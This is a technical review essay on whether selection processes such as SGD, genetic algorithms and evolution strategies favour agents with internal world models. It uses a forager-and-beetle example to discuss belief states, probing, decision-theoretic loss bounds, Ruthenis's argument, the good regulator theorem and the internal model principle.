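# Whether Gradient Descent and Evolution Select for Agents That Model Their Environment

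## World models, and how gradient descent and evolution select them

A world model is internal structure in an agent that carries information about the current state of the agent's environment, how that environment changes, or both. Engineers build world models into some agents on purpose. Other agents come from processes that reward only performance, regardless of how the agent produces its behaviour. These processes include biological evolution, evolutionary search on a computer, and much training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the standard method for training neural networks, and it adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each computed from a random sample of experience. All of these processes may still give a systematic advantage, called a *selection pressure*, to agents that model their environment, and researchers disagree about when they do.

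A small example introduces most of the terms. A forager hunts a beetle that shelters under one of two logs. Each minute the forager can wait, turn over the left log or turn over the right one, and the hunt ends with a meal if it turns over the correct log. While the forager waits, the beetle stays where it is with probability 0.9 and crosses to the other log with probability 0.1. If the forager turns over the wrong log, the disturbance makes the beetle cross half the time. These probabilities are part of the environment's *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The forager's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and any goal it has. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes a policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history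 $h_t$ of observations and actions so far and the task $g$.

The forager sees the beetle only occasionally, so its current observation does not reveal the full state. This condition is called *partial observability*. Suppose the forager saw the beetle go under the left log and has not seen it since, and that a minute without a sighting is no evidence about which log it is under. The probability that the beetle is under the left log is 0.9 after one minute, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after two, and about 0.55 after ten. The forager's *belief state* is the probability distribution over hidden states given its history, which at two minutes is (0.82, 0.18).

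If the forager has one search left, its best option is to search on the left, which succeeds 82% of the time. A *reactive policy*, which chooses from the current observation alone, cannot tell which side to search when no beetle is in view. It must treat "last seen left" and "last seen right" alike, and if both are equally common it succeeds half the time. Giving two different histories the same memory state is called *aliasing*. The shortfall from the best achievable performance, here 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, is called *regret*. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, divides regret by the best achievable success rate, which gives a normalised regret of 0.32/0.82, or about 0.39. Nayebi also points out that the classical theory proves an agent *can* act optimally by consulting a belief state, but leaves open whether a successful agent *must* carry one.

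### Three things called a world model

Some researchers use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state. For the forager, this would be a pattern of activity that stands for "the beetle is on the left". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define the idea precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. A network's early layers turn observations of a world into activations, and the network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps those activations onto a simplified description of the world. This definition leaves out the effects of actions, and good behaviour alone does not show that a network meets it. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li et al. see no use in calling that table a model of the game.

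In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, "world model" usually means a predictor of what follows each action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. An agent could have a state representation without such a predictor. For example, it might register "left" but have no information about what would happen if it waited. The distinction is less clear when some information is hidden. For the forager's confidence to fall from 0.9 to 0.82 at the right rate, its memory must somewhere encode the beetle's habits, which are part of the transition function.

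In a third usage, a model represents only what the task needs. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update recomputes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the possible next states. As *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes, such a model can leave out whatever has no bearing on the task. It can even be false. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal, where the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal. A model that mixes up two equally distant cells still assigns every action its correct value, even though it misrepresents the maze.

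World models also differ in how they arise. In *World Models* (2018), a large network first learns to model the environment without any reward, and a small controller then learns to act with that network's help. The designers trained the network to predict, so they know which part of the system contains the model. An *implicit world model* arises in an agent trained or selected only for performance, with no objective for predicting the environment. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for one in an agent that had learned the survival game Crafter from reward alone. They edited game states and recorded the output of the agent's value function, the component that estimates future reward. A diamond is useful only to a player who holds an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine it. In 95.6% of the test cases, the value function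 ranked the state with both a diamond and a pickaxe above the states with only one or neither. Estimating reward is itself a kind of prediction, so this is not a perfectly clean example of an implicit world model, but the training target is a single number that doesn't include the rules of mining.

### What the training procedures receive

Take the forager as a neural network and train it by a *policy gradient*, the most direct use of SGD on behaviour. The network gives each action a probability, draws its actions accordingly and plays out one hunt. For every action taken, the algorithm computes the return, which is the sum of later rewards with distant ones discounted. It also computes the direction in which to move the weights to make that action likelier in that situation, and it moves them in proportion to the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the update for the basic algorithm,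 REINFORCE, as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1} G_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $\gamma$ for the discount factor, $G_k$ for the return from step $k$ and $s_k$ for the situation in which the agent took action $a_k$. A return of +1 raises the probability of the action taken and a return of −1 lowers it, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates. If one weight sets the forager's chance of searching left through a logistic curve, the chance starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, then one successful search on the left lifts it to about 0.512.

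SGD uses the network's wiring to calculate how each weight affects the probability of an action. But the return is the only measure of success in the formula, and it multiplies terms about actions. The formula doesn't measure whether any activation tracks the beetle.

A *genetic algorithm* copies the fitter members of a population and mutates the copies at random. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a simple one to evolve networks with more than four million weights that play Atari games. In each generation, every network plays, and its total score is its fitness. The top $T$ networks become parents. The algorithm then picks a parent at random, copies it, adds Gaussian noise to all the weights, and repeats this until the new population is one short of full. The last place goes to an unaltered copy of the best network, chosen by running each of the top ten for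 another 30 episodes. This signal carries even less information than a return attached to actions. Apart from deciding which network is kept unaltered, the scores only determine which networks become parents, and every parent is equally likely to be copied.

An *evolution strategy* keeps a single set of weights and perturbs it. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that, at each step, adds many random noise vectors separately to the current weights and runs an episode with each result. It then moves the weights towards the perturbations in proportion to their returns, which estimates a gradient without backpropagating through the network. It also tests the mirror image of every perturbation. If raising a weight slightly gives a return of 0.7 and lowering it by the same amount gives 0.5, that pair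 pushes the weight up. Because the randomness is in the weights rather than in the actions, as it is in policy gradients, the method needs only one number from each episode and doesn't have to track which action deserved the credit.

Researchers now use evolution strategies on large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, using a population of only 30. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reports experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

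Suppose one forager updates a belief about the beetle, and another stores a response for every sequence of glimpses that occurs in training. If they act identically in every training episode, they earn identical scores, and a genetic algorithm has no basis for preferring one. Any pressure towards world models must therefore come from differences in behaviour, either in situations that training has not yet presented or in the slightly altered copies that the next update produces.

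### Three tests for a model

Researchers, unlike the training process, can look inside a network. Their most common tool is a *probe*, a simple function fitted to predict some fact about the environment from the network's activations. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) applied a linear probe to recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from moment to moment as a form of memory. The networks took no actions and learned only to estimate future reward in a simulated mouse task, where an odour comes before a reward but one trial in ten omits the reward without notice. The probe accounted for 67% of the variance in the ideal belief state, a probability distribution over 25 hidden states. The same probe accounted for 41% in untrained networks, so only the difference of 26 percentage points can be attributed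 to training.

Powerful probes make the problem worse. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", in which a good enough decoder identifies objects from retinal activity, although the retina does not itself recognise objects. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes and use control tasks, described by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, which a probe can solve only by memorising. Li and colleagues add that a model counts as learned only if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input. When a probe fails, the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it. Even a well-controlled success does not show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

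Researchers can address this last doubt with an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and watch the behaviour. If they rewrite the forager's "left" as "right" and it walks to the right-hand log, the representation helps cause its choice. In the classic case, which Li and colleagues retell, a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews had a neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, but it doesn't show that the neuron accounts for everything the network does, or that the network predicts the effects of its actions. If an intervention doesn't change the behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the representation is unused, when the network stores the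 same information in several layers and the experimenter edited only one. Naderi and colleagues ran a weaker test, in which they changed the input instead of the activations. Their experiment shows that the output respects a rule of the game, but it doesn't locate anything inside the network that represents the rule.

The remaining test doesn't require access to the agent's internals. Richens and colleagues reconstruct the transition function from an agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose the forager can see the beetle and bets on how often it will stay put in ten one-minute waits, each starting with the beetle on the left. For each $k$, the forager bets on either "at most $k$ times" or "more than $k$". If the true probability is 0.9, a competent forager bets on "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 8 and switches to "at most $k$" at 9, which gives an estimate of 9/10. Letcher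 and colleagues use a related method with richer information. From an agent's Q-values, its numerical estimates of how much each action is worth in each state, they infer the dynamics that would make those estimates consistent.

Reconstructing a model from an agent's choices shows that its policy contains the information, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts, because the procedure takes only the policy as input. It would recover a model from a vast table of stored choices as easily as from a forager that thinks ahead, so Richens and colleagues make no claim about use. The method can also miss a model if the agent has learned the dynamics but plans badly, because it will then choose badly. A probe might find a model that cannot be recovered from those choices. The result also depends on *goal depth*, the number of sub-goals an agent must achieve to complete a goal. When goals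 concern only the very next state, even an optimal agent's choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The original proof assumes a fully observed environment and an agent that does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops both assumptions, but the reconstruction is less accurate when the agent acts at random.

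### The competing positions

Much of the theory consists of *selection theorems*, results that infer something about an agent's internal structure from the performance for which it was selected, a programme that Wentworth set out in *Selection Theorems*. The main positions are these:

- Performance falls as an agent's beliefs move away from the true state, so selection for performance favours accurate beliefs, above all where, as *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* argues, the environment forces an agent to fit its policy to the details of its situation.
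- An agent that achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the transition function, as Richens and colleagues hold.
- When observations hide part of the state, low regret requires memory that keeps apart histories with different futures, which is Nayebi's position.
- Selection favours models that are useful for the task over models that are accurate, a view that draws on Grimm's value equivalence.
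- Reactive policies and stored responses are enough, because, in the phrase of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the world is its own best model.

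## The argument that performance falls with the distance between belief and truth

The most explicit argument that selection favours accurate beliefs comes from AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis's post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* Ruthenis asks why ready-made responses fail in some environments, and what an agent must contain when they do. In the post, a world model is the agent's own estimate of the belief state, such as the forager's 0.82 for the left log and 0.18 for the right.

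### From stored responses to a model of the state

Ruthenis describes how an agent interacts with its environment using four maps from *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. *Observe* turns the state of the environment into an observation. *Orient* combines the observation with the agent's internal state to produce a new internal state, *decide* turns that internal state into an action, and *execute* turns the action and the current state of the environment into its next state. When the beetle runs under the left log, *observe* yields a glimpse of it, *orient* stores "left" in the forager's internal state, *decide* produces the action of turning over the left log, and *execute* determines the result. Each map can involve chance. Ruthenis concentrates on *decide* and tries to work out what it must contain.

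An action counts as near-optimal if it leaves the agent able to collect at least a fraction $r$ of the best total value still available, with $r$ close to 1. The core assumption is that an action that does well in one state is likelier to do well in a similar one. Ruthenis writes this as

$$P(\text{an action near-optimal in } e_k \text{ is near-optimal in } e_i) \propto \frac{1}{D(e_i, e_k)},$$

where $D$ is some measure of the distance between two states.

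The agent begins with a memory of $M$ cases, each pairing an observation with a near-optimal action. Memory size, training time and the supply of data all limit $M$. Ruthenis favors stored responses by assuming that training has spread the cases evenly across the environment, with no near-duplicates.

With such a memory, the simplest method is to look up the stored observation that most resembles the current one and repeat its action. This works to the extent that similar observations come from similar states. A better method finds every stored case that looks similar enough and interpolates between their actions, which is roughly how Ruthenis thought the language model GPT-3 worked. The agent could also keep adding cases, recording which of its own actions turned out well, so that its memory fills with examples from its current situation. But none of these methods helps if nothing in memory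 is close enough to the present situation, which is nearly always the case in some environments.

For those environments Ruthenis splits the work in two. A function called *model* takes everything the agent holds, including its stored cases and recent observations, and returns a probability distribution over the current state. A function called *optimize* draws one or more states from that distribution and computes a good response to each. The agent's success now depends on how far its distribution lies from the actual state, and no longer on how far away the nearest stored case is. Putting this new distance into the core assumption gives

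$$P(\text{near-optimal performance}) \propto \frac{1}{D(\text{belief}, \text{true state})}.$$

If this is right, an agent with more accurate beliefs performs well more often, so any process that selects for performance favors more accurate models.

Ruthenis also gives a condition for when this pressure appears. Let $\bar d$ be the average distance from a state to the nearest stored case. Let $g(r)$ be the distance over which good actions typically transfer. To find it, take each state and ask how wide a circle one can draw around it such that the best action for a random state inside the circle almost certainly achieves the fraction $r$ at the centre, then average the radii. The agent needs a world model when

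$$\bar d > g(r).$$

A larger memory lowers the left side. The right side is lower when the target is stricter or when small differences in the environment call for different actions. Ruthenis admits that the two functions are too unwieldy to use in practice. Computing $g(r)$ exactly would require knowing the best action in every state, which would make the theory unnecessary.

### How much of an environment memory can cover

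Suppose the forager now searches a burrow with 20 tunnels, each open or blocked independently of the others, which gives $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible situations. If the right response in one situation is no guide to the right response in any other, 1,000 stored cases cover only about 0.1% of the situations. A forager that chooses between two responses, and guesses when it has no stored case, would succeed about 50.05% of the time, barely better than if it always guessed. Ten more tunnels would cut the coverage to about one situation in a million.

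A model helps only if computing the action from the state takes fewer resources than storing the action, and that depends on how the right responses are determined. Suppose a coin toss fixed the right response to each situation. Even a forager that knew the state of every tunnel would still need a table of 1,048,576 answers, because almost certainly no much shorter calculation would reproduce them. Suppose instead that there is food in one chamber and the right response is a route to it. The forager can store where each tunnel leads, note which ones are open, and search outwards from where it stands, checking each tunnel at most twice. This takes at most 40 checks and replaces a table of about a million routes.

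Memorizing routes also works better in the burrow than in the worst case. A route through five tunnels works whenever those five are open, which is true in one configuration out of 32, or 32,768 in all. A modest number of well-chosen routes might therefore serve the forager well. The 0.1% figure describes an environment where nothing transfers from one configuration to another, and most environments allow some transfer.

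The example also shows that an agent needs more than a belief about the current state, a point that Ruthenis's formalism leaves in the background. To work out a route, the forager must know which tunnels are open and also where each one leads, and where the tunnels lead is part of the transition function. Ruthenis defines the value of an action by the best course of events it can begin, so *optimize* needs some information about what each action leads to.

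### Correlations and distant rewards

Ruthenis's companion post of August 2022, *Convergence Towards World Models*, deals with this missing part. It treats a world model as a set of statistical correlations in the agent's input. These range from object permanence to the tendency of a pizza to appear half an hour after a friend mentions having ordered one. A selection pressure is also a correlation, between certain actions in certain circumstances and good feedback. Every reward or penalty thus carries some information about how the environment works.

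Ruthenis pictures the environment as a network of variables. At each time step, every variable takes a new value that depends on its previous value and on the variables that feed into it. The agent can read some variables and set others, and its reward depends on the values of a few. If the agent can set the rewarded variable directly, it needs to know nothing else. If its action works through one link, it needs to know the rule for that link and the current values of everything else that feeds into the rewarded variable. Each further link adds a time step and brings in more variables. If every variable has three inputs, up to 3 present values can affect an outcome one step away, and up to 243 can affect one five steps away. Ruthenis allows that some of these influences may reliably cancel, so that a coarser summary is enough. Even so, an agent whose reward is many links away from its actions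 generally has to take more of the environment into account. A forager rewarded for touching a log can ignore beetles, whereas one that must survive the winter may need to keep track of beetles, weather and rivals.

Ruthenis concludes from this that the agent will tend to learn as many correlations as it can and then look among them for the ones its reward depends on, since it does not start out knowing which those are.

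The network supports the claim that distant rewards require more knowledge, but not the stronger claim that performance falls with the distance between belief and truth. Learning a correlation that has no bearing on reward never improves an action, so neither a policy gradient nor a genetic algorithm rewards the agent for it, and it takes up capacity that the agent could use for something else. Ruthenis also assumes that the agent can work out which of its responses earned the reward, but does not explain how. The companion post itself describes a way for learning to stall. If the agent finds a variable that usually moves together with reward and builds up well-practised rules for controlling it, a new rule aimed at the reward itself may add so little that it never displaces the old ones. The agent then gains little from a better model of whatever lies between that variable and the reward.

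### What a mistaken belief costs

The premise of the whole argument is that worse beliefs bring worse performance. For single choices, decision theory can test this.

Let $p$ be the probability distribution that the agent's evidence best supports, and $b$ the one it acts on. The *total variation distance* between them, $\mathrm{TV}(p,b)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When there are only two states, it is $|p-b|$, where $p$ and $b$ now stand for the probability of one of the states. Suppose that utilities lie in a range of width 1. Then the expected utility of any action under $p$ differs from its expected utility under $b$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(p,b)$.

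Now let $a_p$ be the best action according to $p$ and $a_b$ the best according to $b$. Going from $p$ to $b$ lowers the expected utility of $a_p$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(p,b)$. According to $b$, the action $a_b$ is at least as good as $a_p$. Going back from $b$ to $p$ lowers the expected utility of $a_b$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(p,b)$ again. Adding the two losses gives

$$U_p(a_p) - U_p(a_b) \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,b),$$

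where $U_p$ is expected utility according to $p$.

Statisticians have long known this bound for classifiers, and *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers based on convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses it to put an upper limit on the extra errors that result from acting on an estimated probability. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same bound for forecasts in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If a decision maker acts as if a forecaster's probabilities were correct, the loss in any task with utilities between 0 and 1 is at most twice the average gap between those probabilities and the actual frequencies.

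The forager example shows how loose the bound can be. Two minutes after the sighting, the evidence gives the left log a probability of 0.82. A forager that believes 0.51 will search on the left and lose nothing, although the bound would allow a loss of 0.62. If it believes 0.49 instead, it will search on the right and succeed 18% of the time rather than 82%, a loss of 0.64 when the bound allows 0.66. The two beliefs are nearly the same distance from 0.82, but they lead to different searches because they fall on opposite sides of one half.

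So the bound limits the harm a bad belief can do, but it does not guarantee any harm. That is a problem for Ruthenis's argument, which needs inaccurate beliefs to reduce performance. In an example from Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), a forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain on days when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% on days when it is 80%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% does just as well with these forecasts as with perfect ones.

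Hu and Wu also prove a result in the other direction. Whenever forecasts miss the true frequencies, there is some task with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which trusting them lowers the payoff by at least the average squared error. For the rain forecasts, the loss on the worst such task is between 0.04 and 0.4. An inaccurate belief therefore always lowers the payoff on some task, but an agent may never face that task in its particular environment.

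### How varied stakes make accuracy pay

Variation in the stakes turns this possibility into a steady pressure. Suppose one log remains, the beetle is under it with probability $p$, and a beetle is worth 1. Turning the log takes effort $\lambda$, which depends on how heavy the log is. On average, turning the log gains $p - \lambda$, so the forager should turn it whenever $p$ is greater than $\lambda$. It actually turns the log whenever its belief $b$ is greater than $\lambda$. If $p$ and $b$ are both above $\lambda$ or both below it, the forager makes the right choice. If $\lambda$ falls between them, the forager either leaves a log that was worth turning or turns one that wasn't, and in both cases it loses $|p - \lambda|$ on average.

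Take $p = 0.8$. If every log costs 0.5 to turn, every belief above 0.5 leads to the right choice, and selection cannot distinguish a forager that believes 0.51 from one that believes 0.8. Now let the price vary evenly between 0 and 1. The expected loss is the sum over all the prices that fall between belief and truth:

$$L(b) = \int_{\min(b,p)}^{\max(b,p)} |p-\lambda| \, d\lambda = \frac{(p-b)^2}{2}.$$

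A belief of 0.6 now costs 0.02 per log, and a belief of 0.5 costs 0.045. Every error costs something, and larger errors cost more. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the price varies only between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Belief (evidence supports 0.8) | Loss if the price is always 0.5 | Loss if prices spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Loss if prices spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
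| 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |

When prices fall in a narrow band, errors that move the belief into or across the band cause large losses, and other errors cause none. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) states the general result that if the probability density of prices is at least $m$ everywhere between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at least $(m/2)(b-p)^2$. A single fixed price does not guarantee this lower bound.

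*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics to work by Shuford and others in 1966. It also points out that scoring answers simply as right or wrong corresponds to a single decision threshold of one half, so an environment that awards one point for each correct guess exerts only the weak pressure shown in the second column of the table. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connected choices between two options with the whole family of *proper scoring rules*. These rules penalise a stated probability once the outcome is known, and a forecaster expects to do best under them by stating the probability it actually believes. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) interprets Schervish's result to mean that a scoring rule represents a collection of future yes-or-no decisions whose thresholds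 the agent does not yet know.

Different environments therefore reward different kinds of accuracy. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) shows that evenly spread prices lead to the squared penalty, while extra weight on prices near 0 and 1 leads to a logarithmic one. A homeowner deciding how much to pay for fire insurance cares whether the chance of a fire is 0.01 or 0.0001, but such a small difference near 0 or 1 rarely matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If selection works on an agent through decisions like these, it should make the agent's beliefs precise where its choices depend on them and leave them less precise elsewhere. Nayebi's theorems about memory also work by reducing predictions to yes-or-no bets.

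This support for Ruthenis is limited, because Levinstein assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the event it is betting on. The forager breaks that assumption whenever it turns over the wrong log and disturbs the beetle. In a longer task, a mistaken choice can also lead the agent into situations it would otherwise have avoided, so its eventual loss may be much larger or smaller than the formula for a single bet gives.

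### Where the argument falls short

Ruthenis's formula cannot be literally correct. A probability never exceeds 1, but a constant divided by a distance grows without limit as the distance shrinks. If the constant were 0.5, a distance of 0.25 would give a "probability" of 2. This is easy to fix with any function that falls with distance and stays between 0 and 1, such as $1/(1+D)$.

The shape of the curve matters more. Under Ruthenis's formula, a given improvement in belief is worth more as the agent gets closer to the truth, but with evenly spread stakes it is worth less. When the evidence supports 0.8, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 saves the forager 0.025 per log, while moving from 0.7 to 0.8 saves only 0.005. Decision theory therefore supports a pressure that corrects large errors quickly and weakens as the agent nears the truth. If greater accuracy requires any extra memory or energy, selection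 should stop somewhat short of the truth.

The distance measure is a more serious difficulty. Ruthenis leaves it open and compares our universe, at the moment when someone creates an artificial general intelligence, with two altered versions. In one, all the galaxies beyond the Solar System have changed places. In the other, aliens who evolved in place of humans build the same AI. The first is physically much further from the original, but the AI's best plan would hardly change, whereas with alien creators it would need a different plan from the start. The burrow has the same problem. Suppose the forager knows a route through five open tunnels. Blocking one of them ruins the route, while changing all 15 of the other tunnels leaves it usable. If distance means the number of tunnels that differ, the core assumption fails here.

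One could instead define two states as close when the same actions work in both. The core assumption would then be true by definition. The conclusion would also be correct, but only as the claim that agents do badly when they are wrong about things that matter for their actions. It gives no reason to expect them to be accurate about anything else.

"True state" is also ambiguous. After two minutes the beetle is under one log or the other, and no belief based on the evidence can match the truth every time. A forager that is certain of the left log is exactly right in 82% of hunts and completely wrong in the rest, so its belief lies 0.18 from the truth on average. The belief of a forager that gives the left log a probability of 0.82 lies about 0.30 away on average. The overconfident forager is closer to the truth by this measure, but with evenly spread stakes it loses about 0.016 more per decision.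 Levinstein makes a similar point with an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a probability of zero has a smaller total absolute error than one who gives each a third. The squared and logarithmic penalties do not have this defect. Selection over many episodes favours the belief that the evidence best supports, and Ruthenis's argument is sound only if "distance from the truth" is a measure that such a belief minimises.

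Even with these repairs, the argument does not establish that an agent needs a model when memory fails. A simple rule may still work in situations the agent has no stored case for. A forager that always keeps the wall on its left will find its way through many burrows with no map and no record of which tunnels are open. Showing that a model would be useful also does not show that small changes could build one, since that depends on how gradient descent and mutation search for solutions.

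Ruthenis considers the need for a world model, under the stated conditions, a strong consequence of the formalism, but is more cautious about goal-directed search. *Optimize* has to return a good action, but it might extract that action from the state by a fixed procedure, more as a calculator does, rather than by comparing possible actions against an objective. An agent that learned to make such comparisons would be what alignment researchers call a *mesa-optimizer*, a product of optimisation that is itself an optimiser. Ruthenis concludes that the conditions under which search becomes necessary still need to be derived. The companion post likewise treats planning as only one of several ways to get from a model to an action, alongside a constant response and a lookup table that takes modelled variables as its input. Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda*, from September 2025, depends on the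 distinction between modelling and search. It aims to produce a powerful world model with no agent on top of it, though Ruthenis concedes that this may be harder than expected.

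## The case that general competence requires a model of the environment's dynamics

Ruthenis starts with an agent's beliefs and asks how they affect its performance. Other researchers start with the assumption that an agent performs well and try to prove that it must contain a model. If such a proof holds for broadly competent agents, then any process that selects for broad competence will also produce world models. The strongest results of this kind concern the transition function, which Ruthenis's formalism does not emphasize.

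### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt to make this case is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They hoped to give neuroscience a theoretical basis. The brain regulates an animal's survival, so if they could prove that regulators must be models, researchers would know to look for a model in the brain.

In their set-up a system is in some state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the entropy

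$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out.

Suppose a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another when the system is in the same state. If it shifted some probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in any given state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but choosing among them at random gains nothing, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that does so unnecessarily complex. Without this randomness, the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

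A regulator can meet the good regulator theorem's definition of a model without containing any information about its environment, because a constant function is also a function. Suppose a forager can leave its burrow open or plug the entrance, and a plug keeps the nest dry in any weather. A forager that always plugs the entrance achieves zero entropy in the outcome, and its action depends on the weather only in the trivial sense that it never changes. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes this point and also notes that low entropy need not be good, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F achieves it too. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models.

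*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator. An agent counts as a good regulator here if, from some starting points, it and its environment stay within a set of good states indefinitely. An observer can then assign to each of the agent's internal states a set of environment states that the agent treats as possible, and these "beliefs" will change consistently as sensory input arrives. For the forager that always plugs its burrow, the belief is that the weather could be anything. Virgo and colleagues accept that a model can be this trivial, and they regard it as the observer's interpretation. But if every good regulator has such a model, selection for good regulation does not favor agents with richer ones.

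### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) looks for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The main change from the original theorem is that information arrives in two rounds, and the agent learns its task only in the second.

Suppose the forager catches glimpses of a beetle in the evening and decides in the morning whether to turn over a log. Depending on what it saw, the probability that the beetle is under the log is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8. In the morning it learns how much effort the log will take, measured as a fraction of the beetle's value. If the effort is always 0.5, its memory only has to distinguish 0.3 from the other two probabilities, because the forager should turn over the log at both 0.6 and 0.8. But if the effort may be either 0.4 or 0.7, its memory has to distinguish all three, because the forager should turn over the log at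 0.6 but not 0.3 when the effort is 0.4, and at 0.8 but not 0.6 when the effort is 0.7.

Wentworth describes the later information as choosing which "game" the agent plays. If the games are varied enough, any two evenings that support different probabilities call for different actions in at least one game, so an optimal agent has to remember them differently. Two evenings that support the same probabilities never call for different actions, so an agent that stores as little as possible remembers them alike. Writing $M(x)$ for the memory that the agent forms from first-round information $x$, we get

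$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

The memory therefore corresponds one to one with the agent's belief state.

This is much closer to a genuine model, and it shows again why varied stakes matter. But the theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that the agent is exactly optimal and that its memory is as small as possible. A policy gradient does not penalize memory use, so the forager can keep the whole list of glimpses. The theorem also leaves the form of the memory open, since any code with one symbol for each belief state would do. And the memory represents the state of the system, not how the system changes.

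Wentworth treats the result as one example of a selection theorem. In the wider programme, researchers study what each such theorem implies about how an agent represents beliefs and goals, what its inputs and outputs are, and which of its parts play these roles. The Kelly criterion from gambling theory is an older example. Suppose gamblers repeatedly bet on heads at even odds, using a coin that lands heads with probability $p > 1/2$, and each always stakes a fixed fraction of their current wealth. In the long run, wealth grows fastest when that fraction is $2p-1$, which is 20% when $p$ is 0.6. After enough rounds, the richest gamblers will be those whose stakes fit the true probability, if there are any. But a gambler might stake 20% out of habit, without representing the number 0.6 anywhere.

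### The internal model principle

According to the *internal model principle* in control theory, a controller that tracks a signal perfectly must, under suitable assumptions, contain a copy of the dynamics that generate that signal. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) presents this principle as the rigorous replacement for Conant and Ashby's slogan.

A feedback controller receives only the error, the difference between what the system does and what it should do. When the error is zero, the controller gets no information about how the signal will change next. It must still produce the right response, so its internal state has to change in step with the source of the signal. For example, a car needs extra throttle to hold its speed on a steady hill. A cruise control that sets the extra throttle in proportion to the current error supplies none once the error is gone. An integrator, which adds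 up past errors, keeps its value when the error disappears, so it can hold the extra throttle constant. This constant value is a very simple model of a constant slope. If the hills rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same frequency.

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) proves an elementary version of the principle for systems with finitely many states. The proof assumes that the whole system settles into perfect tracking from any starting point, and that the controller runs on its own while tracking is perfect. It also assumes that the controller is coupled to the source of the signal closely enough to distinguish the source's states. A further version derives error feedback, instead of assuming it, from the requirement that tracking stay perfect when the system's parameters change.

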